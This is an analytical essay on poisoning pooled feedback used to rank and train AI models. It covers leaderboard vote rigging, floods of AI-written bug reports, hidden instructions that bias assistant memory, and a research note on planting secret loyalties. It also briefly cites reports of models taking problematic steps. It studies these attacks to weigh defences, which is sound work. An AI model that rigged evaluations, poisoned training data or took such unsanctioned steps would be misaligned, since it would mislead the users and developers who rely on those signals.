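An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its answers. Asking a model for its name usually works, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the name. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of many prompts from 22 models, then trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. With the best prompts, the classifiers identified a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy.

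The team then simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise didn't vote. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, and casting them required about 206,000 prompts because the model rarely came up. The lowest-ranked model needed only 381 votes to rise four places.

The paper's claim that moving a top model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes holds for six of the eight such moves it reports. Pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, probably because it already had 77,509.

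*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs far fewer prompts to raise a model's ranking by voting on every pair of models. In the paper's simulations, 20,000 such votes raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the target. One model gained five or six places without appearing in any of the rigged comparisons. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but gains of this size took thousands. When the attacker had to identify 25 models from their answers, the average gain was three to five places.

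*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) tested how strategic votes affect model rankings, using a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Up to 10,000 strategic votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were often enough to raise a model two or three places. These results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack in which every vote is honest, so a moderator looking for dishonest votes would find none. The attacker writes prompts in a language that suits the target model and then votes for whichever answer is better. In a simulation, Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. The simulation probably exaggerates the attack's effect, because the team made the new votes by copying old ones, sometimes from languages with as few as 20 comparisons. Chance wins among those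 20 could therefore be copied thousands of times, while a real attacker would have to collect new results.

Someone who can submit models to a leaderboard can raise a target model's rank without voting. Adding ten copies of a model that loses to the target but beats the target's competitors moved one target from 19th to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places.

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as Fleisig's dataset, so a gain that took 2,000 votes in that dataset might take 100,000 on the live site. Arena's coding and search rankings are closer in size to Fleisig's dataset.

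All three teams worked offline to avoid corrupting the real ranking. In early 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker would be hard to notice.

### What Arena can do about it

When Huang's team contacted Arena in August 2024, the site already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote. By the time the team published its paper, Arena was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. The researchers estimated that without such protections the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier each time. This would add about $7,000 to the cost of moving a model from fifth to first if only the prompts that lead to votes had to be new, and about $450,000 if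 all prompts did.

Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't in the comparison. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking to help identify anyone who copies it, but this would give honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

In tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker rigging votes to raise a model's ranking cut the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of their votes normally, and lost less than 15% of the gain in ranking. Discarding votes that contradicted past results reduced the gain only from about ten places to six or seven.

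Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter copied models by giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.7 to 2.8. They also recommend weighting groups of prompts equally, which would limit what an attacker could achieve by writing thousands of prompts in one language, such as Hungarian.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy updated in April, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results. The policy doesn't mention any checks for false votes, so it's unclear which of the protections discussed in 2025 are still in place. It allows Arena to show new and leading models more often, which gives accurate scores sooner but would also help an attacker find the target model. A model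 with 1,000 votes should also be much easier to move up or down the ranking than one with 77,509.

### What happened to curl

Vulnerability reports get much more scrutiny than votes, so handling them takes a lot of work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have described that work in unusual detail.

In September 2025, curl's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week, most of which didn't describe a real security problem. Checking a report usually involved several people and took between a few hours and several days, according to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

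Many of the bad reports came from people using AI to look for bounty money. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that curl received seven submissions in 16 hours in January 2026 and ended its bounty programme at the end of that month.

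The quality of reports to curl then improved. In March, the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, still without paying rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April he no longer considered junk reports a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

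Better tools probably played a large part, since maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js told Stenberg they had seen the same thing, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. But tools can't be the whole explanation, because the project had just removed the money.

The better reports were harder to handle. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and they were long and detailed, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. For several days in October it received about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

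Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to keep only more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says the flood of reports was the only reason for the change, and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit some flaws. So the flood has already weakened a security procedure, even though most of the people sending reports were presumably trying to help.

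On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, after curl had asked for the scan (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Within nine days, the curl team had confirmed five of them and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. One report recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

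### Who reports AI incidents

An incident report is a claim that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Anyone can submit one to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors review submissions before publication. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. This protects its staff from a flood of public reports, but it also makes a genuine warning from an outsider easier to miss.

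The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" more narrowly, to mean formal notices to a government body, usually from a company that has to send them. Under that definition, an outside attacker usually can't file a report but could cause one, for example by staging something that looks like an incident on a company's system.

The Forum warns that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that they "obscure genuinely actionable signals". Vague definitions would also lead companies to report different things, making their figures hard to compare. Deadlines that assume a company has already finished its investigation can produce unreliable reports. The Forum's members would have to file many of these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the definitions narrow. Still, Curl's experience suggests the warning about volume is reasonable.

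Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator might consider problematic. The cases came from both internal testing and real use, and included failed attempts. Most weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

No one has suggested that outsiders faked any of these cases. But reading 30,000 of them at ten minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A rule requiring companies to report every case could shift much of that work to a regulator.

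### Flooding and falsifying

Flooding reviewers with false reports can work even if they reject every one, because they have less time for the real ones. To change what reviewers conclude, a false report has to be believed, but one may be enough. The forged complaints against Tor relays had both effects, taking up the operators' time and leading some hosting companies to wrongly suspend machines.

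Rigged votes falsify the result directly, but it takes many of them. Nobody reviews each vote, so there are no reviewers to exhaust. In curl's case, the team was flooded with reports. There's no public evidence that anyone sent them to wear the team down, but someone could deliberately flood a team this way to hide a genuine report.

False reports can also mislead reviewers simply by outnumbering the real ones. Suppose an agency receives 20 real reports and 80 false ones each week. Its staff accept 90% of the real reports and mistakenly accept 10% of the false ones. They therefore accept 18 real reports and eight false ones, so 69% of the reports they accept are real. This share is called precision. If p is the share of incoming reports that are real, s the share of real reports that staff accept and f the share of false reports that they accept, then

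precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens as the number of false reports grows but the staff stay equally careful. The last column assumes that the staff have time to read only 200 reports a week and choose them at random.

| False reports per week | Precision | Real reports accepted if staff read everything | Real reports accepted if staff read 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 69% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
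| 800 | 18% | 18 of 20 | about 4 of 20 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 18 of 20 | fewer than 1 of 20 |

With 800 false reports, more than four in five accepted reports are false, even if the agency hires enough people to read them all. For 69% of accepted reports to be real again, staff would have to accept only 1% of false reports instead of 10%, without rejecting more real ones. If they can't, they may start to distrust every report, including the 18 real ones they accepted.

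Reviewers can tell real reports from false ones more reliably when they can check the claims themselves. Curl's developers have the program's code and can run a reporter's demonstration to see whether it works. A government agency usually can't confirm a report about a chatbot this way, because the same prompt may produce a different answer and the company may have updated the model. The company's logs might show whether the report is true, but then the agency would be relying on evidence from the company it is supposed to oversee.

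## Who would poison these pools, and what would it cost?

Receiving 8,000 false reports a week would cause a regulator serious trouble, but this would happen only if someone had a motive to send them. Commercial rivals, criminals, protesters and governments might all have reasons to corrupt a pool, and most of the evidence about how they behave comes from outside AI.

### Rivals and criminals

A rival would probably want false positives, because a competitor's chatbot that starts refusing ordinary questions about law or programming will lose some customers. The rival could open accounts to rate answers, or post doctored jailbreaks on forums where developers collect them. It could also vote for its own model on a public leaderboard, which would do less damage but benefit the rival sooner. The nearest precedent is the unproven allegation that Kaspersky tricked other antivirus companies into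 flagging clean files. It illustrates one deterrent, which is that a company needs staff to carry out such a plan, and they can later talk to reporters.

Spammers and fraudsters more often want false negatives. The groups that marked their own mail "not spam" on Gmail are the clearest example. A fraudster might use chatbot ratings to promote a fake product or an easily exploited coding habit, but there are quicker ways to promote a product. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* reports a Microsoft warning about "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions. These instructions can enter an assistant's long-term memory and bias its later answers to that user. They don't affect other users, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run.

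Criminals also take part in bounty programmes. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker suspected of links to the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker was extorting. Those reports were apparently genuine, but a record of good reports would be useful to someone planning to submit a bad one.

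### Protesters and governments

Protesters usually want to punish or discredit a company, and many will do it without pay from their own accounts, as people did when they gave CNN's app one-star ratings. Some now target AI companies. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to feed damaging text to the companies' web crawlers, according to Futurism. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers in about seven months, and reports that such campaigners once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

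These campaigns target web pages, not ratings or safety data, and the DuckDuckGo error may not have involved training. An AI search tool can repeat a false claim as soon as it finds the page. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing about an invented hot-dog-eating championship. Chatbots were repeating the story within 24 hours, far sooner than companies normally retrain a large model.

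The Reddit group could easily switch to manipulating ratings, though. If 1% of its followers each rated a single answer as instructed, that would produce 460 ratings from genuine accounts.

Governments have used pooled reports mainly to silence people, as in the mass complaints against critics of the Vietnamese state. A government that wanted to poison AI could also control whole datasets by bribing staff at a data supplier or breaking into one. Even criminals manage similar break-ins, and Anthropic describes ShinyHunters affiliates who breached one software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers the most ambitious aim, giving advanced AI systems a secret loyalty to someone who then uses them to seize power. There's no public evidence that any government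 has tried this.

Some state campaigns probably buy accounts on the open market, where researchers can see the prices. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced a price index for fake accounts in December 2025. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another.

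### What 300 ratings would cost

The Cambridge index tracks what vendors charge to receive the text message a website sends to verify a new user's phone number. Between July 2024 and July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan because of SIM card prices and photo ID rules. Worldwide, a verification averaged $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

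The verifications don't always work. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the number belonged to a physical SIM card or a virtual one, which many platforms block.

Cambridge doesn't highlight a price for any chatbot, so the table uses the US average. It assumes the attacker wants to get 300 false ratings into the training data, somewhat more than Hillel and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It also assumes the attacker pays for failed verifications. In the last row, the company trains on only one rating in 100, so the attacker has to submit 30,000.

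| Ratings submitted | Ratings per account | Accounts | Cost if 90% of verifications work | Cost if 21% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 30 | $9 | $37 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | $87 | $371 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | $8,700 | $37,000 |

The attacker also has to hold the conversations. If the chatbot gives the false answer 43% of the time, as GPT-5 did, collecting 300 false answers takes about 700 conversations. At one minute each, that's about 12 hours of work, which costs about $175 at $15 an hour. The 30,000 ratings would take about 1,160 hours and cost about $17,000 in wages, unless the attacker automated the work.

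The estimate leaves out the varied internet addresses the attacker would need, and numbers that work 90% of the time probably cost more than the average. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. As a rough check on the estimate, 300 chatbot ratings would cost about 15 euros if sold at the same rate.

Lack of money would rarely stop a company or a government, and even a student could afford the smaller campaigns. But these sums pay only for submitting ratings, and nobody has shown publicly how many ratings it would take to change a commercial model. Fake accounts matter less for the other pools, because doctoring a jailbreak report takes skill more than many accounts, and corrupting a shared dataset takes access to its publisher.

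### Account networks that already exist

Networks of nearly thirty thousand accounts already use AI services. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. One commercial network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

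Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
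| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to the other, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Companies can evidently hire these account networks instead of building their own, and a poisoner presumably could too.

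The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and has used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

None of this is evidence of poisoned feedback. Anthropic's account of the copying mentions no false ratings, and a company that trains on Claude's answers has good reason to want them to stay accurate. Much of the traffic also went through Anthropic's interface for programmers and other companies' cloud services, rather than the chat window where people usually rate answers. The figures do show that someone can run thousands of false accounts on an AI service for long enough to make heavy use of it.

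In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Even a 99% cut to Alibaba's total would leave 1.5 million exchanges. Measures that make copying impractical might therefore do little to stop an attacker who needs only 300 ratings.

### Why attackers might not bother

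A person who submits 300 false ratings gets no confirmation that they had any effect. The company may ignore them or filter them out, and the next model may not appear for months. If that model has changed, the attacker can ask it a few questions but won't easily learn which prompts or accounts were responsible. Copying a model gives much quicker results, so a copier can test many methods, which a poisoner can't do if each result takes two months. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

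Suppose one attempt costs $550, roughly the price of 300 ratings using unreliable phone numbers and paid labour, and has a 1% chance of success. The attacker would spend an average of $55,000 to succeed once, which many organisations could afford. But at one attempt per model, with a new model every two months, a hundred attempts would take almost 17 years. Promoting a hundred false claims at once would avoid the wait, but it only suits an attacker who doesn't mind which claim succeeds, and it gives the company a hundred times as much to notice.

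Someone who just wants a harmful answer can usually get it more easily with a jailbreak or from another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, since the company's classifiers block such work on stronger ones. Anthropic doesn't report that Zhipu or the researcher tried to corrupt a classifier.

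In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at an AI ethics conference in 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue more broadly that most businesses needn't pay for models hardened against attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening it. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model handles attacks as well as other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. Hardening is then worthwhile only if z is less than pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points to be worthwhile, even before counting the extra expense of training.

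Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can cost much more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs k times as much, their starting assumptions give a limit of

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k at 100, that's about 48 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on how bad an attack would be.

They take poisoning least seriously, rating it "Unrealistic" for attackers without full knowledge of the system and setting p close to zero. They argue that careful tests often find it ineffective, and that companies can check who labels their data or return to an older copy. An attacker who has to change a lot of data could also put that effort to better use elsewhere.

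### How well the argument fits the record

The near-zero figure is the researchers' own judgement. They looked for real cases, mainly in MITRE ATLAS, and found no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. But they left out cases without another detailed source, which would probably exclude MITRE's VirusTotal entry, and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. The second rule would exclude most attacks on pooled feedback, because marking spam as legitimate or clicking a thumbs-up button doesn't require machine learning. Their eight case studies include neither the doctored files that fooled Microsoft nor the campaigns against Gmail.

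The formula also fits poisoning badly. It counts each attack as one bad prediction, but *Rapid Poison* showed that a few doctored reports can make a classifier block a whole subject. And a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own conversation, so someone who wants other people's code to be insecure, or other people's questions refused, has to change a shared system.

The security record supports the sceptics on one point. Many of the attacks hit systems that showed results quickly. VirusTotal displayed which engines flagged a file, spammers could send test messages to their own Gmail accounts, and anyone could watch CNN's rating fall. A large chatbot trained on ratings every few months gives attackers no such quick feedback. Cursor's coding agent, which can change every five hours, comes closer. So does a jailbreak classifier that a company retrains within days, because an attacker can send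 a harmless question and see whether the classifier blocks it.

But people have also attacked pools for no reason that outsiders could work out. Nobody has publicly established who sent the antivirus company AVG its waves of bad samples, or what the senders gained.

Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and commercially successful companies whose models other businesses build on. They call it realistic that a hacker could break into such a supplier and poison its models to reach its customers. The leading AI developers are clearly suppliers of this kind.

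### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the user feedback or safety data of a deployed chatbot or its safety classifiers. The familiar cases don't qualify because Gmail's spam filter isn't a chatbot, Tay's users probably did much of their damage without changing the chatbot itself, and the GPT-4o case involved no attacker.

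Security companies list other incidents that don't fit either. Lakera includes a model that learned from GitHub code containing hidden prompts, which is a case of poisoned public code. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware that researchers found in Hugging Face's top trending model repository in May 2026, but malware can harm people who download a model without affecting what the model has learned. Vectra AI also found no figure in analyst reports or surveys for how often data poisoning happens.

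The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Microsoft found the 2013 poisoning after a large and visible failure. A chatbot that repeats one false claim, or a classifier that blocks one obscure subject, would cause much less trouble, and its developer might blame an ordinary training error.

A large campaign would be harder to hide. Anthropic traced the copying networks to particular companies through IP addresses, request details and other technical clues, and a poisoner with 24,000 accounts would risk being traced the same way. A poisoner with 300 accounts would probably attract much less attention.

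## Which defences work, and what do they give up?

If accounts have no limit on how many ratings they can submit, an attacker needs only one account to submit 300 false ones. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user.

### Limits on each account

Suppose 10,000 honest people rate a chatbot's answers. If 100 of them give 200 ratings each and the rest give two each, the pool holds 39,800 honest ratings. The table shows how many accounts an attacker would need under different caps to get 300 false ratings into the pool or to supply 1% of it.

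| Cap per account | Honest ratings kept | Accounts for 300 false ratings | Accounts for 1% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,800 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 ratings | 20,800 | 30 | 22 |
| 1 rating | 10,000 | 300 | 102 |

If an attack depends on the number of false ratings, lowering the cap from ten ratings per account to one means the attacker needs ten times as many accounts. If it depends on their share of the pool, the attacker needs only about five times as many, because the lower cap also discards half the honest ratings that a cap of ten would keep.

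Decreasing weights are a gentler version of the same idea. If an account's second rating counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on, then 100 ratings from that account count as about five.

Neither method stops someone who buys accounts, and in many countries a phone verification costs well under a dollar. Nor does either do much against a crowd of real people, like the reviewers who attacked CNN's app. The most active contributors may also be the most accurate. On PhishTank, the people who voted most made the fewest mistakes, so a strict cap would have discarded much of the best evidence.

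Identity checks make each account more expensive for an attacker. X requires people who rate its Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 per account per month. They warn that stricter checks would also exclude legitimate contributors. Someone who has to show photo ID before reporting a dangerous answer may not bother, or may be afraid to report it. The checks also don't detect when a real person is lying or a thief is using someone else's account.

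### Reputation earned by past accuracy

Vipul's Razor, a spam filter that pooled its users' reports, gave more weight to people who had been right before. Its creator describes the method in Haskins's *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (2005). When a logged-in user reports a message as spam, the software reduces it to a short code that identifies other copies. Each code has a confidence value from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam), which depends on how many trusted people have reported it and how trusted they are. Users can also report that a message isn't spam, which lowers the value.

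When trusted reporters largely agree about a message, the system gives a trust point to a few of the people who agreed and takes one or more points from people who didn't. The system started with a handful of trusted people, including Prakash, and gradually extended trust to newcomers whose reports matched theirs. A spammer therefore has to report a lot of spam correctly before gaining enough trust to protect any.

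Prakash co-founded Cloudmark, whose products used the same pool of reports. By 2005 more than a million people were contributing. Prakash said Cloudmark's desktop filter was at least 98% accurate, compared with about 90% for the free version of Razor. But both used the same reputation system, so the difference came from better ways of recognising copies and doesn't show how well that system worked.

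Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published a fuller test of a similar system. A new user's trust starts at 0, and each day on which the system rewards the user for an early, correct report moves it a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1. After n rewarded days it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. To reach a trust threshold θ, an attacker therefore needs at least

n = log(1 − θ) / log(1 − α)

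rewarded days. With α at 0.1 and θ at 0.9, that's 22 days. With both at 0.3, the values the team used on real reports, it's one day.

The attacker also needs enough trusted accounts to exceed the system's threshold for calling something spam, which the team set at 0.2% of the number of trusted users. For its largest group, 34,803 users, that is about 70 accounts with full trust or 230 that have only just qualified.

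In tests on reports to a large email provider, acting on a single report from a trusted user would have caught 43.8% of the spam that had got past the existing filter. Requiring more than one trusted report sharply reduced that share. For more than a third of the spam messages, trusted users reported at least a day earlier on average than everyone else, and waiting for a second trusted report would have lost some of that lead time.

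These tests contained no known attackers, so Zheleva and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. When trust grew slowly and one bad report cut it by 90%, the system kept the malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of the honest ones. Some malicious users got in despite these strict settings if they behaved well more often.

The main way to beat a reputation system is therefore to build up a good reputation over time, though stealing one may be quicker. Prakash was particularly worried about spammers taking over computers that belonged to senders with good reputations. A stolen account with a good record of jailbreak reports would be just as useful to a poisoner.

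Reputation systems work best when someone can eventually check who was right. A developer can test whether a reported jailbreak works, but it's harder to say whether a person was right to dislike an answer. If the system rewards agreement instead, it will penalise an honest person who notices something everyone else has missed.

### Knowing where data came from

A developer that discovers a dishonest contributor will want to remove everything that person supplied. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends keeping a record that makes this possible. The record should list each piece of data's source and every later change to it, and people should be able to add entries but not alter old ones. Cryptographic signatures show who made each change.

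Developers would need such a record to clean up after an attack like Phantom Transfer, though someone would first have to work out which supplier was compromised.

A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. According to the guidance, content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, also don't by themselves show whether the content is "true". The antivirus vendors that passed on doctored files in 2013 could have signed every one of them in good faith.

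Detailed records also conflict with privacy. Anthropic separates feedback from users' IDs before using it, and a complete record of where each rating came from would reconnect them. A company could instead give each user a random code, which would let it delete one person's ratings without storing a name beside them. But anyone who could match the codes to accounts could still identify the users.

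### Medians, trimmed means and preference tuning

Suppose ten people score an answer from 1 to 10. Eight honest people give it 8, and two attackers give it 1. The mean is 6.6, but the median is still 8. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores is also 8.

The median fails once attackers outnumber honest raters, which is easy on a subject that few other people rate. It also adds little to a thumbs-up button, since the median of a set of yes-or-no votes is the majority's choice. And if the two people who rated the answer 1 were experts who had spotted a dangerous error, the median and the trimmed mean would filter out their ratings too.

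Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) adapt trimming to preference tuning in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They assume that an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the comparisons between answers. Their method fits a model of what people prefer, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that best fit the model, and refits the model to them. It repeats this until the fit stops improving much.

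They prove upper limits on how much worse the final system can be than the best one. When the data cover every kind of behaviour well, the limit shrinks somewhat more slowly than ε, so cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% makes it about 40 times smaller. Under weaker assumptions, the limit shrinks in proportion to √ε or ε^¼, so the same cut makes it only about ten or three times smaller, respectively. Few honest people rate answers on obscure subjects, so the strongest result is unlikely to apply there.

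The method assumes that preferences can be modelled as a weighted sum of known features, and it requires the developer to estimate in advance what fraction of the data is corrupt. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned data stays in. If it's too high, the method discards the honest comparisons that fit that model worst, which will often come from people with unusual tastes.

Some raters exaggerate their preferences to make a model reflect their own views, without wanting to break it. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods aren't strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make one of them produce an almost arbitrarily bad result.

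By a classic theorem about voting, any fully strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, their average satisfaction can therefore be as little as 1/k of what the best available model would achieve, or 1% with 100 raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs of answers each rater judges. This again assumes simple preferences, and also that the model can adjust each feature independently.

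The guarantee suits a small panel better than a crowd. One part of the limit on lost quality is proportional to k/√n. For ten paid raters (k) who each judge 10,000 pairs (n), k/√n is 0.1. For a million users who each judge one pair, it's a million, which makes the guarantee useless to the developer. The method might still work better in practice than the proof guarantees.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

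Instead of counting supporters, a system can require support from different camps. X's Community Notes does this, and Meta has adopted X's algorithm. It models each person's rating of each note as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software learns from past ratings. If a note's support comes only from people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for most of it. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X normally requires this to be at least 0.40, along with other checks.

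This is harder to cheat than a simple vote, but an attacker can still use accounts that only appear to disagree with each other. In simulations on X's own data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7% when they limited the attacker to the range of viewpoints their simulated accounts had achieved, and zero for notes the system had already scored as clearly unhelpful. Ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30.50.

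Four of the paper's seven researchers work on Community Notes. The research covered only the central formula, but X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. After the research, X added another check, in which it asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and compares their score with everyone's score. If the two differ too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000 per note.

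A chatbot company could use the same defence by choosing at random which users to ask about which answers, so that an attacker couldn't decide what to rate. But random sampling is a poor way to learn about a new jailbreak that only three people have seen.

An attacker can also use ratings to suppress a good note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated people. The algorithm has a filter for unreliable raters, but once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the filter stopped working and no helpful notes got through. When bad raters targeted only helpful notes with a particular viewpoint, between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to suppress them.

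On X, which has about 1.5 million raters, 12% would be 180,000 people. The result is more worrying for a smaller pool or a subject that few people rate.

Even when every simulated rater was honest, the system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a small test where everybody rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The algorithm works well with plenty of ratings, but a new warning has few.

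Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows how this affects the real system. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, and Meta publishes about 6%. X's formula pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. If a note has k ratings, their average, after adjusting for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, has to be at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

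The note needs an average rating of 0.44 if it has 90 ratings, but 0.80 if it has only nine. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check and found that a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

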